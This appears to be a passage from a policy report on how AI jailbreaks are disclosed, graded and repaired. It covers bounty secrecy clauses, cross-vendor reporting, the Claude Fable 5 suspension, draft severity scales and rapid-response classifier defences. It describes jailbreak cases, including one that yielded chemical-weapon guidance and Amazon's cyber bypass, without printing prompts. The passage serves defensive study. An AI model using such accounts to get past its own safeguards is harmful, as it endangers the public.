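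Vendors may not fix a flaw even when the researchers reporting it have good contacts. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for OpenAI and knows people at many other vendors. In Gleave's experience, the labs listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards, and do not promise to act. Researchers without such contacts have trouble even reaching the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that vendors often provide no clear way to do so, and that they have had to write to acquaintances on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding.

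### Bounties and their secrecy clauses

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, work well enough for conventional security. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* reports that in 2026, researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI, working within OpenAI's bounty programme, got into an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They told OpenAI, which reviewed its systems and fixed the flaws. The company could verify the break-in and had an obvious interest in ending it.

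Bounties for jailbreaks are rarer and stricter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading vendors with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and for those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that route is a bounty. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades submissions by criteria researchers cannot see. Some of these programmes run for only a month or two and cover one product or one kind of attack, so someone who finds a jailbreak when no suitable programme is open may have nowhere to send it.

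The agreements matter most when a jailbreak affects several vendors. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither sentence mentions other vendors. If a researcher submits a jailbreak to Anthropic and then discovers that it also works on Gemini, Anthropic's clause, read literally, forbids telling Google, which is outside the programme. The researcher could argue that the success on Gemini is a separate finding about another company's product, but the jailbreak text is the same, and Anthropic's clause covers it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. A cautious researcher would ask for consent and wait, but the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote set no deadline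 for an answer.

The order of reporting therefore matters. A finder who tells every vendor before joining a bounty is under no such restriction at the time, though the early disclosure might disqualify the submission from a reward. A finder who joins first may lose the right to warn anyone else. This gives finders an incentive to report only to whichever company pays, which is a bad outcome when the jailbreak also works on other companies' models.

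Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is justified, since a successful submission to a weapons bounty may contain usable instructions for a weapon as well as a method for getting more of them. They propose that agreements keep covering harmful answers and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period, to notify governments, and to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Reporting to other vendors would do the first vendor very little harm, because a private report to a competitor's safety team does not make the method public, and the competitor has strong reason to keep it secret until its own model is safe.

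The agreements may also discourage people from taking part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that it would silence participants, leave them without recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and offer everyone else no responsible way to report. One wrote that the work was in their field but signing was "a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away.

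### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says such programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing a jailbreak "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products.

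Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some repairs are quick, since a defender can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two sides seem to be describing different repairs. A vendor can probably teach a classifier to recognise one known method quickly, but removing the tendency that the method exploits is much harder, as Anthropic found when further training only delayed many-shot jailbreaking. Even so, Google's reason concerns how long a full fix would take, and doesn't explain why the company would not want a detailed report in the meantime.

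Cost might be a better argument for Google, though the company is not on record as making it. FAR.AI estimated in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 on Grok 4.5. A bounty that paid more than that for each new jailbreak would reward people for producing them in bulk. To avoid this, a vendor could pay once for each general method, or accept reports without paying, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks.

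Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two in-product reporting tools. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the report or let the user track it. The other is a legal form for content that breaks the law in the user's country, and Google warns on the form that submitting it does not guarantee action. Both tools cover a single answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it, so even an attentive reviewer would see the answer but might not learn how the user got it.

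Google has no jailbreak bounty, while OpenAI and Anthropic do, but outside graders do not seem to give this difference much weight. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, looked at disclosure and bounties in its summer 2026 index. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade covers much more than reporting routes, so readers cannot tell from it which companies have a jailbreak bounty.

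### Anthropic's more open programme

Anthropic has a second programme, with nearly opposite terms, for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Shortly after the model launched in June 2026, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* dates its return to 1 July, and Anthropic set up the programme after that. Anyone may submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

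For a cross-vendor jailbreak, the permission to tell other vendors is the most useful term in any of these programmes, because it removes the ambiguity of the bounty agreements. The finder still has to contact the other companies, most of which have no equivalent programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyberattacks and secretive about weapons. The timing fits, because the company needed to show the government a credible process. Another explanation is that security researchers have spent decades agreeing on how to disclose software flaws, so an open programme for cyber jailbreaks could borrow their rules, while biology has no such tradition. Leaked help with a biological weapon might also do more lasting harm than leaked help with a cyberattack. These considerations could justify different rules on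 publication, but they are much weaker reasons for different rules on telling another vendor in private.

### One jailbreak reported to many vendors

Barton-Cooper's case shows what a finder goes through without a coordinator. On 9 September 2025, while building research software at MATS, he realised that a prompt in it could become a jailbreak with minor changes. He took two to three hours to get it working reliably on one model. Within about three days, he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, without adapting it to each. He had been planning to publish the software with the prompt included, and would have unknowingly released a cross-vendor jailbreak if he hadn't thought to test it.

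He began contacting vendors that month, using official channels where he could find them and informal ones where he could not. The official channels differed between companies and had overlapping restrictions, and some vendors had none. A finder in this position has to read several sets of terms, work out whether complying with one would prevent reporting to another vendor, and decide alone how much detail is safe to send to each.

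xAI's reply is the best documented. Its bounty terms direct reports about model behaviour to a general safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, which the timing suggests was the same one. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon of mass destruction. He received only an automated response.

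xAI did not reply to Barton-Cooper's report. When he tested later Grok models, they resisted the jailbreak far better, but he could not tell whether his report had anything to do with it. xAI may have used his detailed report to fix the weakness without saying so, or it may have improved its model for other reasons. A one-line reply would have settled this for him and for anyone else deciding whether the address is worth using.

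By his account, some developers fixed the weakness while others kept releasing new frontier models without fixing it. About a year after the discovery, he published his results with the prompt removed. He has offered a fuller version on request to affected vendors and government AI safety institutes. The vendors have not given their own accounts, but his main claims are modest and a company could easily contradict them.

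Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might prefer not to answer a jailbreak report because of liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer that documents the risks of its model creates a record that could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". As evidence that liability worries vendors, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that at least one vendor cared about liability, but not that any vendor left a report unanswered because of it. An understaffed inbox would explain xAI's silence just as well. The theory is also weakened by the fact that an email a company received and ignored is itself a record, and probably a more damaging one in court.

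### Going public

Many finders instead post on X, which is free, earns them credit immediately and reaches every vendor on the same day.

The best-known person to take this route goes by Pliny the Liberator. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, he claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted examples, along with what he described as the model's internal instructions. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic did not confirm that the instructions were genuine and said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

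Pliny's post drew a public response from Anthropic, while Barton-Cooper's detailed private report to xAI drew none. Because these are two different companies, the comparison shows only that researchers can have a bad incentive to post publicly instead of reporting privately. Anthropic's response also settled little, because Pliny and the company disagreed over whether the posted model answers were harmful enough to count, and no independent body was in a position to decide.

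In July 2026 Pliny reportedly claimed to have a method that worked on all models, and said he was withholding it. This keeps the method from attackers, but it also prevents others from testing it, and vendors can't use it to fix their models unless he gave it to them privately. "All models" is a strong claim, since FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided jailbreaks that month produced no universal one on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Pliny may well have had something those tests missed, because FAR.AI combined only publicly known techniques. Until someone with access to the method reports which models, requests and numbers of tries it involved, the claim is weaker evidence than even HiddenLayer's list of successes.

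Frustration with vendors can also push people to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what happens when a vendor threatens legal action or breaks its commitments. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

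### How long to keep a finding private

Once a cross-vendor jailbreak is published, attackers can use it on every affected model that its vendor has not yet fixed. This is the main argument for an embargo, and it is stronger than for a single-model jailbreak because the embargo has to last until the slowest vendor is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks.

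The main argument for early publication is that keeping a finding secret does not stop others from discovering it. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 for publishing the many-shot paper. After Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak, for example, Pliny posted one built on a related idea, which Barton-Cooper believes Pliny reached independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone else has a 10% chance of finding a particular jailbreak each month. The chance that someone else has found it is 19% after two months and 72% after a year. A short embargo therefore adds little risk. Permanent confidentiality is much worse for the vendors that were never told, because the jailbreak will probably reach attackers eventually, while those vendors' models are still vulnerable.

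An embargo also protects the public less when attackers can easily find another jailbreak. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for $58 and $278 respectively, so keeping one of them secret protects the public only from people who lack the skill to assemble another. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. A working universal jailbreak for either model would be rare, and publishing it before the repair could do real harm. The best-protected vendors therefore have the most to gain from embargoes, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic run the strictest programmes.

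Publishing results while keeping the method private avoids much of the conflict. Barton-Cooper and the MLCommons benchmark both did this. Customers and governments learn which models are weak, and their vendors come under pressure to fix them. Attackers learn this too, as Barton-Cooper acknowledged, but that is probably a small drawback because a person can easily try the same request on four chatbots.

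Embargoes on jailbreaks have no agreed length. The CERT Coordination Center gave vendors between 17 and 50 days in 2025. HiddenLayer's general policy mentions both 60 and 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm in cybersecurity as a few months, during which the finder could still tell other affected parties in private.

### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearing house to take over the work that Barton-Cooper did alone. After an identity check, a finder could submit a jailbreak once, at any time of year. The clearing house would grade it against a common standard, with outside specialists deciding whether the answers were dangerous. It would then notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix, and could host shared data for training classifiers against the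 method. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, with credit and a reward paid by the vendors. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks appeared and how long each vendor took to fix them.

The CERT Coordination Center already performs several of these functions. It accepts reports from outsiders, tells the vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes. In July 2026 a team from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws directly into the center's process. One submission can reach many companies, which spares finders the most tedious part of their job. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on vendors choosing to engage.

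The 2025 advisory suggests that this dependence is a serious weakness. The center told seven vendors about the two jailbreaks, and its public record contains a statement from only one, which disputed the classification. FLARE-AI makes it easier to send reports into the same process, but it does not give vendors a new reason to answer them. Publishing repair times might give them one, if the figures named each company and counted a missing reply as an unrepaired flaw. If vendors refused to supply the information, a clearing house with a working copy of the jailbreak could test their models itself.

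The proposed organisation would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, and it would need better security than most non-profits have. Vendors would pay the rewards and help write the grading standard, which would give them influence over the body meant to check them. Gleave's organisation already tests models for vendors and governments and would be a natural candidate for some of the work, so he has a professional interest in the outcome. But the idea has support beyond the two of them. The Center for a New American Security, SecureBio, Guidelight and the Frontier Model Forum itself have all made overlapping proposals.

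A clearing house would also not release researchers from bounty agreements they have already signed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask vendors to change those agreements now and to keep their reporting channels open all year for every kind of serious harm. Letting researchers tell other vendors about a finding is the easiest of these changes, since Anthropic already allows it in one of its programmes.

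## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of severity

The clearing house for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need an agreed way to grade how severe each one is. In June 2026 the industry had none, and a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was led the US government to issue an order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The jailbreak was narrow and affected one vendor's model, but it is relevant to cross-vendor jailbreaks because Anthropic defended itself by pointing to what other vendors' models could do, and because the grading scale Anthropic later proposed is likely to shape how vendors judge jailbreaks of all their models.

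### Three weeks in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept its users from accessing the same abilities.

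Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took the findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also talked to US officials, more about the abilities of leading models in general than about Anthropic.

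On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. This was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

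The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### "Other models can do it too"

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave nobody new capabilities. In a statement on 12 June, it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them "without requiring a bypass". It later tested this and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of the vulnerabilities.

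If these results are right, an attacker could have gotten the same answers from a rival's chatbot by asking directly, and the answers in the Amazon report did little or no harm. Anthropic chose the models and ran the comparison itself. Amazon doesn't discuss the details of its talks with governments, so outsiders have little to check the results against.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what the jailbreak could have done with harder material, because simple vulnerabilities that eight models can handle can't show how much of Fable 5's ability the method unlocked. The important question was whether the same method would make Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability and only allowed routine defensive work, but its post does not describe any attempt to use the method on harder targets.

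The comparison also doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because Anthropic's classifiers were supposed to block this behaviour and didn't. Anthropic calls the case borderline because it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer it calls the safety margin. It rates as minor any jailbreak that gets only into this margin, a step below a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something harmful. In its view, every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June was minor.

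This argument also creates a problem when several vendors use it. Suppose three vendors' models would all give the same help with an attack. Each vendor can truthfully say that repairing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the other two. If all three reason this way, none makes the repair, even though the attacker would get no help if all three did. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach. The argument does little damage when the behaviour is finding simple bugs, since defenders benefit from that too. But it would also excuse every vendor from fixing a cross-vendor jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon.

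### The government's complaint

A senior Trump administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the calls said the company dismissed the government's first concerns. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. FOX Business also describes the jailbreak as much more serious than Anthropic does. In its account, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

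Officials had some reason to assume the worst. The model had been out for three days, and they had a report, which the administration attributed to a "highly credible trusted partner", of a way around the only safeguards keeping Mythos-level abilities from the public. As CNAS points out, Fable 5's documentation had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and on 12 June nobody in government could rule out that this was one.

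A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call included no details of the jailbreak, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If so, it couldn't have fixed the weakness that day, but it could have taken the model down while it learned more. CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic neither fixed the weakness nor took the model down. The two sides' accounts of the calls conflict, and no public record shows which is right.

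The order was a poor fit for the risk because a rule about nationality does not stop an American attacker. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but said the administration's record on AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

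Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is probably true if any narrow jailbreak is enough to trigger a recall, since no vendor claims it can prevent them all. The rule would be even harsher for a cross-vendor jailbreak. If the government had applied it to Policy Puppetry in April 2025, most major chatbots would have gone offline together.

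When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say whether the original alarm had been justified. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it counts against the order, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

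### The repair

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, a stronger claim than Anthropic's.

Anthropic has not published the number of attempts behind the figure or said how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. Even at a success rate just under 1%, an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed unless account monitoring catches them first.

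Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained before the change that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. A user who tries the Amazon researchers' method today may therefore get much the same list of flaws from the weaker model. That is consistent with Anthropic's position that the list was never dangerous, but it also means the fix mainly satisfied the government and guarded against harder requests made in the same way. The fix covers only Anthropic's products, so it did not affect GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

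### The draft severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software and decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security practitioners, called the proposal significant because the leading AI labs had reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago.

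An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which include other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
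- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, not with hacking, so a jailbreak can be easy to use and still produce output that only an expert could apply.
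- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The assessor starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational", however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

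People can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with other known findings.

A jailbreak's severity level can change over time because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

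*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Who has joined and who objects

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, whose researchers' report set off the suspension, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a partner, but OpenAI is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which later in 2026 released a similar draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework.

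Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's version, which has nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain again matters most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for a platform's ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar and suspects that Anthropic, another founding member, contributed to both, but has not confirmed this.

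Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed a different set. Two of its criteria, the danger of the content unlocked and the number of people able to obtain the jailbreak, resemble Anthropic's. CNAS also separates universality from depth, which is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended automated task. Neither of the other drafts scores depth separately, though it matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. CNAS also wants government bodies to assess the jailbreaks.

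Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public rubrics to replace the hidden criteria vendors use now. The two drafts partly meet that demand, because a finder can now see which questions an assessor asks. But both drafts leave the grading to the vendor, which has an obvious interest in a low score.

### Two jailbreaks on the scale

The Amazon method is easy to score if Anthropic's comparison is accepted and very hard to score otherwise. Policy Puppetry, HiddenLayer's 2025 jailbreak of 21 models, is difficult to score for a different reason. The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, but HiddenLayer reported tests on weapons and violence, so the scores in the right-hand column apply the criteria to harms Anthropic did not design them for.

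| Criterion | The Amazon method (Fable 5, 2026) | Policy Puppetry (21 models, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's evidence; high on the officials' account | Unknown, because HiddenLayer reported no expert check of the answers |
| Breadth | Low: several vulnerabilities, one kind of task | High: several kinds of weapon, and mass violence |
| Ease of weaponization | Unknown | Probably high: much the same text on every model, though the number of tries is unknown |
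| Discoverability | Zero if only Amazon had it; higher if six companies found it within days | Full score from the day of publication |
| Likely level | CJS-0, or much higher on the officials' account | Anything from CJS-0 to CJS-4 |

Almost all of the disagreement between Anthropic and the government is about the first row. With a shared scale in June, both sides would have known that they needed to establish whether the method could get Fable 5 to do something that other models couldn't. Establishing that would still have taken days of testing.

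Policy Puppetry resembles Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak, a public prompt that works across many tasks. Its severity level still depends on whether the answers would have helped someone who already had search engines, textbooks and other chatbots. Many of the models on HiddenLayer's list were probably not capable enough in 2025 to give an expert much help, and the same prompt would rate as more severe if it worked on a more capable model. HiddenLayer also got models to reveal an operator's private instructions, but Anthropic regards that as outside the scale and publishes its own standing instructions.

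### Whether the number of vendors counts

None of the four criteria measures how many vendors' models a jailbreak affects. Breadth comes closest, but it counts the systems and flaws an attacker targets, not the models the attacker uses. A jailbreak that works on one company's model gets the same level as one that works on eight companies' models if they match on the four criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, has the same gap. The Forum wants a cross-vendor standard, meaning a single scale that every vendor would use.

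The capability gain criterion could even make a cross-vendor jailbreak score lower than a single-vendor one. Anthropic scores the gain as low if other AI models can reach the same capability. In defending Fable 5, it relied on models that needed no jailbreak, but the published criterion leaves unclear whether a rival's model counts as an available tool when it too has to be jailbroken. If it does count, a jailbreak that works on eight equally capable models adds almost nothing on any one of them, because an attacker could use the other seven. Each vendor could then score the gain near zero. The drafters could prevent this by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that answer without a jailbreak.

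Even with that change, a newly released model with weak safeguards would lower the severity grade of jailbreaks on its better-protected rivals. If the new model did a dangerous task on request, a jailbreak that made Fable 5 do the same task would drop to CJS-0, as Log4Shell did, even though Fable 5 had not changed.

Other scoring systems do count vendors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI models, gives the formula

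$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

$BV$ is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and $BM$ is the share of tested models. $RT$ is how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects, and $FD$ is how dangerous its output is, both also rated between 0 and 1. A jailbreak with $RT = 0.8$ and $FD = 0.7$, tested on ten models from five vendors, scores 5.3 if it works on two models from one vendor and 8.5 if it works on all ten.

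Under this formula, a jailbreak that works on every vendor's models but has no adaptability and no dangerous output still scores 4.0, while one that is as adaptable and dangerous as possible but works on two models from one vendor scores 6.8. Since $BV$ is a share of the vendors tested, a finder who tests only the one vendor where the jailbreak works gets full marks for vendor breadth. The formula suits a bounty programme deciding which findings to reward. It would be a worse guide for a vendor deciding how fast to repair its own model, because the harm that model can do depends much more on what the jailbreak unlocks in it than on how many competitors' models are also vulnerable.

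The number of vendors matters more to whoever coordinates the warnings, repairs and embargo. In its 2025 advisory, the CERT Coordination Center treated the spread of two low-rated jailbreaks as a risk in itself. On the CJS scale, by contrast, eight vendors could each rate the same jailbreak as low and put it near the bottom of their queues. Anthropic's assessors could use their discretion to raise the level of a widely shared jailbreak, but they do not list the number of vendors among the reasons for doing so.

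Somebody has to test a jailbreak on every vendor's models to count how many vendors it affects. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing, but that promise does not cover telling rival vendors. A weakness that Anthropic grades and repairs could therefore remain in other vendors' models unless the finder or the government tests the jailbreak on them.

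## How vendors repair a disclosed jailbreak

After reproducing a jailbreak and judging how serious it is, a vendor has to choose a repair. The quickest repairs are usually the narrowest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the factors the company weighs: whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what the repair would cost and how much it would affect legitimate users. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but a jailbreak that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

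Vendors publish few other repair times, so the remaining times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | What goes in | What changes | Time | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known text | The reported prompt | A filter in front of the model | Hours | The same text and close copies | Rewritten versions |
| Updating a classifier | A few examples, expanded into many | The classifier | Often 1–10 days | Most attacks of the same type | New types, and subjects the classifier does not cover |
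| Changing the operator's instructions | A rule or warning | The standing text that the model reads | A day for one operator, longer for all of them | Some attacks, including unfamiliar ones | Attackers who write the operator's instructions themselves |
| Retraining the model | Attacks paired with refusals | The model | Weeks or months | Attacks similar to those in the training | Longer or different attacks |
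| Monitoring accounts | Records of past conversations | Who keeps access | Days or weeks after misuse starts | Repeated misuse | Harm from a single answer |

### Rapid response

Blocking known text and updating a classifier both start from a few successful attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a vendor can block similar attacks after seeing only a few examples. They argue that, because nobody has built a model that withstands every jailbreak, vendors should watch for new ones and quickly block the whole class of each.

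They tested this with six known types of jailbreak, including Skeleton Key and many-shot jailbreaking:

1. They collected between one and a few successful attacks of each type.
2. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at many different harmful requests. They call this step "proliferation".
3. They used the originals, the imitations and a set of harmless requests to build a defence.
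4. They tested the defence on new attacks of the same type, on altered versions that it had not seen, and on ordinary harmless requests.

The researchers compared five defences, placing each in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models from Meta and Mistral AI. One was a set of text patterns that a language model wrote and refined until they caught the example jailbreaks. Three used classifiers: a retrained version of Llama Guard 2, Meta's open safety classifier; the same classifier with similar examples added to its prompt; and a simpler statistical one. The fifth added protective text to the end of each user's message.

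The retrained classifier did best. After one example of each type, it cut the success rate of same-type attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over the models. The text patterns cut the success rate of same-type attacks more than fifteenfold, but their effectiveness dropped much more on altered attacks, as one would expect of a repair that looks for particular wording.

The retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks without the imitations and about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per type, counting both same-type and altered attacks. Without imitations, the protective text did better than either the retrained classifier or the text patterns, but it hardly improved when the researchers added them.

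All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, and the retrained classifier added the fewest refusals. The comparison may slightly favour that classifier, because the researchers trained it on harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured refusals on the same collection. The original Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen WildChat.

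These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google that some jailbreak repairs are quick. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the repaired system and adjust. They also assume that the vendor can recognise harmful answers after sending them, since otherwise it would have no examples to use. The first few attacks will still succeed under this approach, which is tolerable if each does little harm but much less so if one answer could cause a disaster.

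### Training a classifier from a written policy

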